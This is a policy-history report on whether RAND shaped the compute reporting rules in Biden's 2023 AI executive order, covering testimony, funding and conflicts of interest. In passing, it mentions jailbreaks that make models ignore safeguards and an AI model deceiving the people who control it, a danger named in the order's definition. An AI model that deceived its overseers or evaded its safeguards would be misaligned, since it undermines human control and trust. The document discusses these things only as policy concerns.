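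The meetings and documents would have been the best evidence of whether RAND helped to write the order. A dated list of meetings could show when RAND first discussed the order with officials, and the documents should include any drafts it sent. But the request for documents was far too broad. RAND has four federal research centers and could hardly have gathered everything it had given the government over more than three and a half years in the two weeks allowed. It could have met a request limited to text it had proposed for the order more easily, and would have found that request harder to refuse.

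Cruz could ask for answers but could not compel them on his own, because he was the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled. He also invited anyone with knowledge of the matter to write to a whistleblower address, which suggests that his staff did not already have the drafts.

The letter and the Benton summary both predate the deadline, so neither shows whether RAND replied. The 2025 Fox News article includes RAND's account of its role but does not mention Cruz's questions. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner described other letters Cruz had sent to federal agencies but did not report any answer from RAND. Cruz's office did not respond to the Examiner's request for comment.

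Those other letters were part of an inquiry Cruz had opened earlier in 2024. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), he asked four agencies, including the Commerce Department, for information about people they had hired to carry out the order. The agencies had until 15 July 2024 to respond. Their answers might show who carried out the order, but probably not who wrote it. Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025, which gave him more power to press RAND, but Trump revoked the order that same month, which removed much of the reason to do so.

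### How far to trust the letter

The letter is partisan, and its main theme is censorship. Cruz alleged that the Biden administration had pushed social media companies to suppress opinions it disliked, and that it now wanted to use AI regulation for the same purpose. He wrote less than eight weeks before a presidential election in which Vice President Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate, and he repeatedly called her the "AI Czar". Only one paragraph of the letter discusses RAND's part in drafting the order.

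Much of the rest is weak. The opening quotation about a "widespread censorship campaign" comes from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case that the administration won because the majority found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. To show that RAND had helped with censorship, Cruz cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on false information and a 2023 RAND report on virtual worlds. He described the report as a call for the government to "spy", but the words he quoted from it are about tracking the spread of false information. Paying for research on false information is not the same as removing posts, and Cruz gave no example of RAND removing a post or asking anyone else to do so.

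He also described the order carelessly. He called Section 4 a plan to control speech, but its reporting provisions concern how companies train, secure and test very large models, not what anyone may say. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model or even considering it, but the reporting duty applied only above thresholds that few companies, if any, had reached.

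These faults do not make Cruz's account of the Politico article false. He cited a published article in his footnotes, so any of its readers could have exposed a misquotation, and RAND's own statements confirm that it made some contribution. But the faults are a reason to separate what Cruz attributed to Politico from what he concluded himself. For instance, the "outsized" role is his own conclusion, which he qualified with "apparently".

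### The missing drafts

None of these accounts reproduces the drafts that RAND is supposed to have written, so "substantial" could mean a page of suggested definitions or a nearly complete section. The accounts also don't name any official who asked RAND for text or received it, so no official has publicly confirmed RAND's statement that its researchers responded to requests.

The accounts also leave open how much of RAND's wording survived the usual agency comments and legal review. To measure RAND's effect on the text, a researcher would need RAND's draft, the version the White House first sent to the agencies, and the later revisions. The public cannot request White House files from Biden's term until January 2030. Unless RAND or a former official publishes the drafts sooner, the best available test is to compare the order with what RAND had already proposed in public. Cruz made this comparison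 when he wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in RAND's September 2023 testimony.

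## How closely does the order match what RAND had proposed?

The order's reporting provisions closely match what RAND had proposed, but the rest of the order matches much more loosely. Six months before Biden signed it, RAND's president recommended to the Senate the provisions' central method, using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. The order also used a compute threshold, 10^26 operations, that RAND witnesses had twice given Congress as an example. Biden adopted none of the six recommendations from RAND's September 2023 testimony in full, although Senator Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six." The order has no equivalent of the most forceful recommendation, a power to hold back unsafe models.

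### RAND's testimony from March to September 2023

Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott set out RAND's public proposals in four appearances before Congress. The proposals were personal opinions, not formal RAND positions, but they built on one another and soon became more specific.

When Matheny raised the idea of tracking AI hardware on 8 March, he also suggested that the government treat it as critical infrastructure, because others could steal or subvert it. He did not specify a size threshold for tracking or a law that would allow it.

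In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny advised a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Defense Department could use the Defense Production Act to make companies report the development or distribution of large clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He also wanted the department to add contract terms requiring cloud companies to screen customers before training large models, and AI developers to protect their models from theft. At the hearing, he made the point about the Act aloud but left out the figures, according to the transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023).

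This testimony is the closest of the four to the order's reporting provisions. Biden relied on the same law, imposed the same kind of duty and applied it to clusters and training runs. Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, compares the order only with Alstott's September testimony, so it omits better evidence for his argument.

On 22 June, Matheny presented nearly the same list to the House science committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). This time he did not name the Act, and he gave 10^26 operations as an example of a large training run. The hearing record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that this was the only one of his figures he read aloud. He also recommended that developers assess the risks before training a model, and run safety evaluations and red-team tests before deploying it.

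Matheny's figure probably fell from 10^27 in April to 10^26 in June because he changed the unit. The April unit, "bit operations", seems to count each operation once for every bit in the numbers it works on. Developers in 2023 commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, so 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations (10^27 ÷ 16). With 8-bit numbers, the result would be about 1.3 × 10^26. Both results round to 10^26, the June figure, at the nearest power of ten. The order also counted ordinary operations, regardless of how many bits each involved.

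On 19 September, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations that he said built on Matheny's earlier testimony (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). He introduced himself as a senior information scientist at RAND, which makes it more likely that he was the unnamed scientist in Cruz's letter. He raised the example cluster size to 10,000 chips and dropped the test based on parameters. He kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which he described as several times more than any earlier AI system had used, but he used it to decide which developers would have security duties, not which would file reports.

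| Date in 2023 | Cluster | Training run | Trained model | Law named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March, Matheny | No figure | No figure | No figure | None |
| 19 April, Matheny | More than 1,000 chips | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 100 billion parameters | Defense Production Act |
| 22 June, Matheny | More than 1,000 chips | More than 10^26 operations | More than 100 billion parameters | None |
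| 19 September, Alstott | More than 10,000 chips | More than 10^26 operations | No figure | None |
| 30 October, the order | 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | At least tens of billions of parameters, as part of a definition | Defense Production Act |

Matheny's more experimental ideas do not appear in Section 4. In April he suggested licensing some chip exports if the seller could slow the chips down remotely. In April and June he called for research on controls inside AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without safeguards.

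### The claim that the order "captures all six"

In a footnote supporting this claim, Cruz told readers to compare the testimony with the order, but he did not match the items one by one. Several of Alstott's recommendations contain more than one demand, so the table below lists each demand separately, beside the closest text in the Federal Register.

| What Alstott recommended | Closest text in the order | Verdict |
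|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters must be reported to the government | Section 4.2(a): owners report a cluster's existence, location and computing power, above a much higher limit | Adopted |
| These clusters must have adequate cybersecurity | No duty on cluster owners | Absent |
| Clusters must have know-your-customer checks for very large computations | Sections 4.2(c) and (d): planned regulations on foreign customers of cloud companies | Weakened |
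| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must keep them secure | Section 4.2(a): developers report what protections they have | Weakened |
| These models must undergo independent assessment before and during training and before deployment | Section 4.2(a): developers report the results of red-team tests | Weakened |
| Insufficiently safe models could be held back | Section 4.4(a): a report to the president with recommendations on oversight | Absent |
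| A safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | None in Section 4 | Absent |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Section 4.4(b): a voluntary framework, backed by conditions on research funding | Weakened |
| Synthetic genetic material above a set length must be screened for danger | Section 4.4(b): the same framework, with no set length | Weakened |

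The order dealt with the subjects of five of the six recommendations, but Cruz's word "captures" overstates the match because it suggests that Biden did what Alstott asked. The only demand Biden met without weakening its substance was the one for reports on clusters.

**Independent assessment.** Alstott wanted someone other than the developer to decide whether a model, or its spread, would threaten national security. If the model was not safe enough, its development and release could stop until the developer fixed the problems. This was in effect a licensing proposal, and he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which companies may not carry out without its permission. At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan asked about jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Alstott answered that the government could check certain models and give "a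 green light or a red light" to their release, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

The order gave no official the power to stop a model, and Section 4.2 did not require developers to hire independent testers. At first, a company that had run no tests had no results to submit. If a model did badly in tests, the company could report the failure to the Commerce Department and still release the model.

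Biden did ask for work that could have led to stronger rules. The Energy Department was to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons, and then had to recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the models concerned. Its recommendations could cover training, deployment and publication, and include mandatory safety evaluations. Alstott's proposal therefore remained open for discussion after the order, but adopting it would have needed a further decision by the president or Congress.

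Alstott proposed a safe harbor in which companies and government bodies could share safety and security problems as they found them and work on solutions together. A safe harbor normally protects those who disclose something from legal consequences, though he did not say which consequences he had in mind. The nearest thing in Section 4 is an advisory board at Homeland Security, where experts from companies, universities and government would give advice on AI in critical infrastructure, including how to respond to incidents. A company could raise a problem there, but Section 4 would not protect it from legal consequences for doing so.

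Lack of legal authority doesn't fully explain this omission. LawAI points out that Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Its examples include agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, which it says fear of antitrust enforcement had prevented. Biden could have used the Act both to demand reports and to offer at least this protection. He used it only to demand reports, which suggests that the drafters were not simply working through RAND's list.

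Alstott's recommendation would have required developers to prevent the theft or leak of their models, and it covered the people who run the hardware as well as those who handle the code. Section 4.2 of the order required developers to describe their protections but set no minimum, so a company with poor security could have complied by reporting it truthfully. The order also directed the standards agency to write guidance on secure development for these models, but Section 4 did not require developers to follow it.

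The law probably does explain this difference. Section 705 allows the government to demand information but not to require better security, and the customer checks apply only to foreigners because of the emergency law they are based on. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create new duties, while Biden had to work with existing statutes.

The weaker wording is therefore poor evidence against RAND's involvement. RAND's staff could have proposed narrower text to the White House than Alstott proposed to the Senate, or White House lawyers could have cut back a more ambitious draft. Biden was also not unusual in avoiding licenses. Executive Order 14409, a 2026 order on advanced AI, does not require formal licensing or preclearance either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

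The order came closer to the substance of Alstott's proposal on screening genetic material. He wanted a universal screening system that its operators would keep up to date, and the order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. But it did not include his suggested minimum length of 50 base pairs (the paired units that make up DNA). Alstott had also specifically named benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, but Section 4.4 does not mention them.

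Screening also had support outside RAND. At the same hearing, Dewey Murdick, the director of a Georgetown University research center, argued that chatbots had not changed much for would-be attackers because information about pathogens was already easy to find. He thought other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably deserved higher priority.

### The limit for computing clusters

The order's limit for clusters was far higher than RAND's. It equaled about 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023, which is 100 times Matheny's figure and 10 times Alstott's. If the chip rating counts sparsity, those multiples fall to 50 and 5.

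This changed what the government would learn. At 40% of capacity, a cluster of 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, one with 10,000 about 290 days, and one with 100,000 about 29 days. So RAND's figures would have covered many clusters that could not train a reportable model in any practical time. But in a month, 10,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations, not far below the largest training runs at the time. Under Alstott's limit, the government would have learned who could build models like those already in use, while the order's limit was more useful for seeing who could quickly build the next generation.

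The order also measured clusters differently from RAND's witnesses, who counted chips, a measure that becomes less informative as each chip gets faster. The order counted operations per second and added conditions on location and networking. This is closer to a suggestion from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, proposed identifying data centers that could perform the threshold amount of computation within a certain time or budget. The order's figures fit that method, because a cluster at the limit would reach 10^26 operations in exactly one million seconds. The fit may be an accident, though, since any two powers of ten would give a round number of seconds.

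If RAND supplied a draft with a cluster limit, either the draft differed from what Alstott told the Senate or someone in the government raised the figure.

### Who else had proposed the same measures

A match between the order and a RAND proposal is good evidence of influence only if the idea was hard to find elsewhere. By September 2023, others were already proposing many of Alstott's ideas. Before Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney opened the hearing by listing ideas he had already heard, including a new AI agency, expert testing of new models before their release, and tracking powerful chips to see who made them and where they went.

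The Defense Production Act had a longer history in discussions of AI. After Biden took office in 2021, CSET, the Georgetown center that Murdick directed, had published *A DPA for the 21st Century*. Its introduction describes the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, but focuses on supply. The Act could help secure the hardware, data and talent that AI needs, and in an emergency the government could decide who got them first. The introduction does not propose that developers report their training runs. CSET is also a poor example of a source independent of RAND, because Matheny founded it.

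AI companies were asking for stronger measures than reports. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, urged Congress to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The article criticizes licenses as a way to enrich established companies and cites the order as proof that the government can require red-team tests without them. Alstott's position on independent assessment was therefore closer to OpenAI's than to Biden's.

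*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, recommended safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and possibly licenses. Later that month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

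These commitments are a more direct source than RAND for some of what Section 4.2 required developers to report. The White House negotiated them itself, and they already covered red-team results and the protection of model weights. It had also supported red-teaming before then. At the June hearing where Matheny testified, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard described a large public red-teaming exercise that her group was organizing with White House support.

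The closest rival proposal is from Fist and colleagues, dated 20 July. They wrote it in response to a White House request for public comments, so it reached the administration by an open and documented route. They recommended that the government set thresholds for the most advanced models, track the data centers able to produce them, require minimum cybersecurity at those data centers, and make operators check the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute. These measures cover nearly everything in the first two recommendations Alstott made two months later.

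It also anticipates parts of the order that RAND's testimony does not. RAND's researchers wanted officials to keep the thresholds flexible as methods improved, and Biden told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. The researchers named three future dangers: science with both civilian and weapons uses, cyber operations, and deception or persuasion. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gives three similar examples, but its third is about a model deceiving the people who control it, while the researchers' was mainly about propaganda and manipulation.

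In April 2023 Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act to require reports on both clusters and training runs. None of the rival proposals described above combined these elements. Matheny also testified before the White House said publicly, in July, that it was preparing an executive order. Alstott's September testimony could resemble the order because he knew what officials were planning, but that explanation is less plausible for Matheny's testimony in April.

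Even so, the resemblance could be innocent. Matheny and Alstott both came to RAND from the White House, and they and the officials who stayed behind could have come away from the same discussions with the same plan. If so, Matheny's testimony would show what people in this small circle already believed, and the order would have looked much the same without RAND's help.

### Where the 10^26 and 10^23 figures came from

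Matheny used the figure of 10^26 operations in his testimony to the House four months before the order, though this may not have been its first public use. About two weeks after the testimony, Anderljung and colleagues also gave 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold. A long paper with many authors takes months to prepare, so the dates do not show who thought of the number first.

The 10^26 threshold was also an obvious choice for anyone who wanted a power of ten just above existing models, so several people could have settled on it independently. A threshold of 10^25 would have risked covering models already on the market, and 10^27 would have left a wide gap above them. A less round figure, such as 6 × 10^25, would have been much stronger evidence of copying.

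The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of RAND's four testimonies has a separate figure for biology. Alstott warned the Senate that AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic, but the biological measures he recommended were aimed at sellers of DNA and DNA-making machines, and his only compute threshold was the general one. The biology figure could have come from unpublished RAND advice, another outside expert or the government's own scientists. It made the order stricter than RAND's public proposals in this one respect, by a factor of 1,000.

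### An unsigned memo on AI licensing

Another possible source is a memo with no author or date, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*. It proposes that the government license three stages of AI development, which are assembling the hardware, creating a powerful model and distributing it. A license to assemble hardware would require good cybersecurity and reports on large training runs. A license to create a model would require safe methods, and a license to distribute it would depend on the results of an independent evaluation. Approval would be harder to get for publishing the weights than for offering the model through a website, because a developer can still improve the safety of a model it controls.

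The memo resembles RAND's testimony in several ways. Its examples of 1,000 chips and 10^27 bit operations are the ones Matheny gave in April. It also suggests model size as a trigger for review, with 100 billion parameters as a reference point. Its list of dangers ends with "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived", a phrase Alstott used in a nearly identical sentence in September. He also divided oversight into hardware, training and release.

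At Matheny's June hearing, Representative Ted Lieu asked whether the government should make its contractors follow the standards agency's framework for managing AI risks. Matheny replied that safety conditions could extend to any company using a federal contractor's computers, and compared this to the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research. He said the rule requires a research organization with a federal contract to make its partners follow the same standards, even on work the government does not fund. The memo makes much the same argument, also using the Common Rule.

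The similarities do not show who wrote the memo. Someone at RAND could have written it, but it could also be the work of somebody else who borrowed from Matheny and Alstott, or from whom they borrowed. The scheme certainly circulated more widely. LawAI's later survey of existing laws uses the same three headings of hardware, creation and proliferation, and introduces the idea with "It has been suggested".

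Most of the memo's text probably dates from between April and July 2023. The author cites a scientific paper from April 2023 and calls a government request for comments from that month "recent". The memo also describes the original LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful AI, which stopped being true when Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. These dates don't show whether the memo came before or after Matheny's testimony of 19 April.

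The memo matters mainly for its legal advice. The author names 50 USC 4555, the codified form of Section 705, as a power the president could use to make companies track and report AI hardware "and perhaps also AI Creation". This is more precise than Matheny's reference to the whole Act, and it is the power Biden used. The author calls this use of the law "novel, though credible" and thinks existing powers could cover only parts of the plan, so the memo also recommends funding conditions and new legislation. The text does not show whether anyone at the White House read it.

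## Who paid for RAND's AI work, and what ties did its leaders have?

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 under its program on the risks of advanced AI, and it let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend the money. No public record shows whether any of it paid for RAND's work on the executive order. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a trustee of a body that helps choose the board of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, owned part of Anthropic. The Open Philanthropy employee who recommended the 2023 gifts sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

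### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple rely on Open Philanthropy for advice on what to support. This is why tax records list Good Ventures as RAND's donor, while Senator Cruz named Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' short entry *RAND Corporation* covers the first gift, and Open Philanthropy's short entry of the same title covers the larger one that followed in October 2023.

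| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training program and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several initiatives, including a training program, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | A training program and a research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
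| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same initiatives as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These seven gifts total $42 million. Open Philanthropy gave $26 million of that after Biden signed the order, so its support for RAND continued after the press and Cruz had criticized the connection. Details of the latest known gift, the one for Canary, come from Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, a third-party copy of the funder's database.

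The stated purposes show only roughly where the money went. For May 2025, Good Ventures lists the same four initiatives, in the same words, that Open Philanthropy listed for October 2023, including a China center still described as "new" 19 months later. The Good Ventures entry for April 2024 repeats the two purposes given a year earlier. For July 2024, Open Philanthropy mentions "multiple initiatives". The August 2024 gift is easier to trace because, according to Good Ventures, Matheny put all of it into the center that Jeff Alstott had directed from the start.

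Cruz's figure of $16 million for 2023 is correct, but his description of it could mislead. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, he wrote that Open Philanthropy gave the money to advance "its" work on "potential risks from advanced AI." That phrase is the name of Open Philanthropy's grant program. At RAND, some of the October gift went to a graduate school and a center on China, neither of which necessarily works on AI risk.

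His figure also leaves out money that may be relevant to the order. Open Philanthropy separately recommended a $14 million gift to RAND for biosecurity, again for Matheny to spend as he chose. He spent it on research into preventing and preparing for pandemics and on training people for the field. Section 4 of the order, where Cruz placed most of RAND's contribution, includes the plan for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. If RAND's staff worked on that plan, biosecurity money is as likely to have paid them as AI money, provided the gift arrived in time.

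### Gifts at the president's discretion

All six gifts up to May 2025 were "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny, in those or nearly identical words. Their entries list the programs he had picked, but no finished product, deadline or budget.

Foundations often give money for a more specific purpose. In October 2023, the same month as Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift, the Gates Foundation committed $13,177,033 to RAND to survey American young people and school district leaders about math over 59 months, according to the Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2023). People outside RAND can check in 2028 whether it carried out that survey, but they could not make a similar check on a fund that helps to "produce information for policymakers".

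Open Philanthropy once gave RAND money for a single study. In 2014 Vermont passed a law that required a state official to report on the effects of legalizing marijuana. The report was due on 15 January 2015, but the legislature provided no money for it. The state found $20,000. Beau Kilmer, a RAND researcher, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures supplied the missing $103,000. Open Philanthropy's entry on the grant, *RAND Corporation*, runs to several pages and includes the funder's doubts that Vermont might not legalize marijuana at all, that cheaper researchers would have written some report anyway, and that RAND's rates seemed "fairly high". The public entry for the October 2023 gift, which was about 100 times as large, is a few lines long.

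The Vermont grant also shows that Open Philanthropy had long been open about wanting research to affect policy. It cited "the potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond" as a reason for the grant. By 2023, the degree of control it kept over the subject of the research had changed.

A discretionary gift gives a donor less say over any particular finding, which counts in RAND's favor. According to the public entries, no one at Open Philanthropy had to approve a research question. But the donor still chooses whom to trust with the money, and Open Philanthropy explained that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security" at the White House, at a Georgetown University research center and at IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence. In March 2023, a month before the first gift, Matheny had told the Senate that the government should consider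 regulating AI and tracking the hardware behind it. Open Philanthropy could therefore predict fairly well what sort of work he would support.

The donor gained another kind of influence by giving repeatedly. It made six discretionary gifts in 25 months and had no evident obligation to make another. A president who wants the money to continue has a reason to use it in ways the donor will like, even if the donor never asks for anything. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this incentive was at RAND, and Matheny's views on AI risk predate the gifts.

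A fund for emerging technology that RAND's president controls also makes unplanned work easier. A researcher assigned to a client's project may need the client's agreement to spend two weeks on something else, but a researcher paid from the president's fund can answer a White House request at once. This would fit RAND's statement that its researchers gave expertise when policymakers asked, although RAND has not said that it worked this way.

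The 2025 Canary gift is closer to an ordinary research grant. It is for a named project over three years, and it is not listed as money to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

### The gifts beside RAND's revenue

RAND's annual revenue is more than half a billion dollars. Open Philanthropy's $16 million is less than 3.2% of that, and would be only 4% if revenue in 2023 had been as low as $400 million. Government clients commission much of RAND's work, including the research at its four federally funded centers. Losing Open Philanthropy's support would not have endangered RAND as a whole.

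That percentage is a poor measure of the gifts' influence on AI policy research, because most of RAND's revenue pays for studies of other subjects and RAND cannot simply move that money to AI. RAND has written that its current AI center relies on donors for the research it starts on its own initiative. Open Philanthropy's share of that center's budget would be a better measure, but the grant entries do not include it.

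Tax filings suggest that Good Ventures provided most of the money RAND received from other grantmakers. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of filings that American nonprofits make each year, lists $50 million from 39 grantmakers since 2020. If the figures are right, the couple behind Good Ventures provided nearly four-fifths of that, with $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024. The next largest grantmaker, Columbia University's trustees, gave $3 million.

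The real share is probably lower, because filings reach the public late and leave out government contracts and individual donors. Grantable does not place the Gates Foundation among the three largest funders, although the foundation's survey grant alone should have brought RAND about $3 million by the end of 2024 if it was paid in equal installments. The $39.3 million is still a useful check on the published gifts. Open Philanthropy's five AI gifts in those two years total $29.5 million, which leaves almost $10 million for other work, presumably including biosecurity.

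### What paid for the work on the order

None of the gifts had the executive order as a stated purpose. The closest match is the April 2023 research fund, which was meant to give policymakers the information they needed for "wise decisions about emerging technology and security priorities". Advice on a compute threshold would fit that description, but so would many other projects.

The April gift is more likely than the October one to have paid for RAND's work on the order. Biden signed the order on 30 October, after his staff had worked on it for months. Open Philanthropy's October award could have paid for last-minute help, or RAND could have started spending the money before it was awarded, but it came too late for most of the drafting. Critics who cite the full $16 million in connection with the order are therefore including $10.5 million that probably had little to do with it.

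RAND could also have paid its staff from other sources. It runs a research center for the Department of Homeland Security, which helped prepare the order's national security measures, and a government contract could have covered some of the advice. RAND could have used its general funds, or staff could have written a few pages without charging the time to any project. Cruz asked RAND to name the people whose pay came from another organization, and an answer might have narrowed the possibilities, but he did not ask the more direct question of which account had paid for the drafts.

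RAND's usual safeguards apply mainly to published research, so they would not have settled the matter. RAND has a board of trustees, sends its reports to expert reviewers before publication, and names the sponsor in each report. Someone reading a RAND study on AI can therefore see who paid for it and judge the argument accordingly. But when a researcher emails proposed wording to an official, the public sees neither the wording nor the name of a sponsor. The official may know who funds RAND, since Open Philanthropy publishes its gifts, but a company that has to obey the resulting rule would not know that RAND contributed to it.

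Review could in principle cover such advice, and trustees could ask to see it. None of the accounts of RAND's drafts mentions whether anyone outside the team checked them or considered a conflict of interest before they went to the White House. The four federal centers' contracts impose additional duties of independence, but these would apply only if a center did the work. The clearest evidence that anyone acted on a possible conflict comes from Anthropic and dates from after the order.

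### Matheny's posts

Matheny has led or served several organizations that either received Open Philanthropy's money or had a stake in AI policy. The earliest was Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he was the founding director. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding and gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, more than twice the total of the seven AI gifts to RAND. The 2023 gifts to RAND therefore continued the support Open Philanthropy had given Matheny's work at CSET.

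Matheny started working at the White House in March 2021 and left well before the order, so he could not have worked on its text as an official, though his former colleagues could have.

The most significant tie is to Anthropic. In September 2023 the company announced that Matheny was one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose purpose is to make Anthropic weigh the public's interests as well as its investors'. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this number was to grow to a majority of the board within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. Cruz's footnote dates the announcement to 19 September, the day Alstott gave the Senate RAND's six recommendations.

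Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a note from Anthropic reproduced in the discussion under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Cruz was therefore wrong to write in September 2024 that Matheny was one of the trust's five members. Cruz had relied on the original announcement, which lists the first trustees.

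The correction does not help RAND much on the main question, because Matheny was still a trustee when RAND's staff contributed to the order and when Biden signed it. Anthropic's stated reason for his departure would have applied just as well in October as in December. Politico also published its article in December, and Anthropic's note does not give the day Matheny left, so it is unclear whether the publicity contributed to his departure.

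Matheny owned no shares through the trust and would not have profited if the order had helped Anthropic. The trust also had little visible power at that point. Its first known appointee to the board, Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, after Matheny had left the trust. Stein-Perlman argues that stockholders may be able to overrule or abolish the trust anyway, and that Anthropic has not published the agreement that would settle the question. But Matheny still had a conflict of interest. As a trustee, he had a duty to the trust's purpose, which is tied to how Anthropic develops AI, while he led an organization whose staff advised the government on rules for the company. Telling White House officials about his role directly would have been a sensible precaution, though they almost certainly knew about it from the public announcement.

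Matheny also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to Cruz, who cited the institute's website as of the date of the letter. Horizon places people with AI expertise in federal agencies and Washington think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy funds Horizon and also supported RAND, including research that Horizon fellows might do there. Cruz did not establish that Matheny was already on the board in October 2023, or that any Horizon fellow worked on the order.

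### Alstott and McCauley

Alstott's earlier work at the White House would have given him a good idea of what kind of text officials could use. The industry ties in the letter are Matheny's and Tasha McCauley's. Cruz did not name any connection between Alstott and an AI company.

Cruz described McCauley as an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND and an advocate of effective altruism who had "just left" OpenAI's board "last November". McCauley had left ten months before the letter, but was still a director on the day Biden signed the order. For a little over two months in the fall of 2023, people with positions at RAND held oversight roles at two of the companies most likely to train a model above the threshold.

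This was probably less damaging for RAND than it looks. An adjunct is an outside associate, not a regular staff member, and Cruz offered no evidence that McCauley advised anyone on the order. McCauley left OpenAI's board when the company brought back Sam Altman as chief executive and replaced most of its directors. One of Cruz's own footnotes cites a Reuters story about former board members warning against trusting OpenAI to govern itself. People who leave a company on those terms are unlikely to have been serving its commercial interests, although the dispute became public only after the order.

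### How Matheny hired Ben Buchanan

The Washington Examiner's documents show that Matheny hired Buchanan for the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's CSET. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, so the government bore the cost rather than a private donor. Cruz argued in 2024 that such hires raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows would serve their organizations' funders. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so shared opinions do not prove that a donor gave instructions. Buchanan denied breaking any law or ethics rule. He said Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government and that both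 Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies

Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces it to the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna launched in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune, and notes that it funded AI safety before either company existed. Transformer gets most of its own money from the same grantmaker, but the history is not in dispute. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, the chief executive, about the impression of an "Anthropic Foundation", and he rejected it outright.

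Some of the money had gone from the philanthropists to the companies. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic later hired Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

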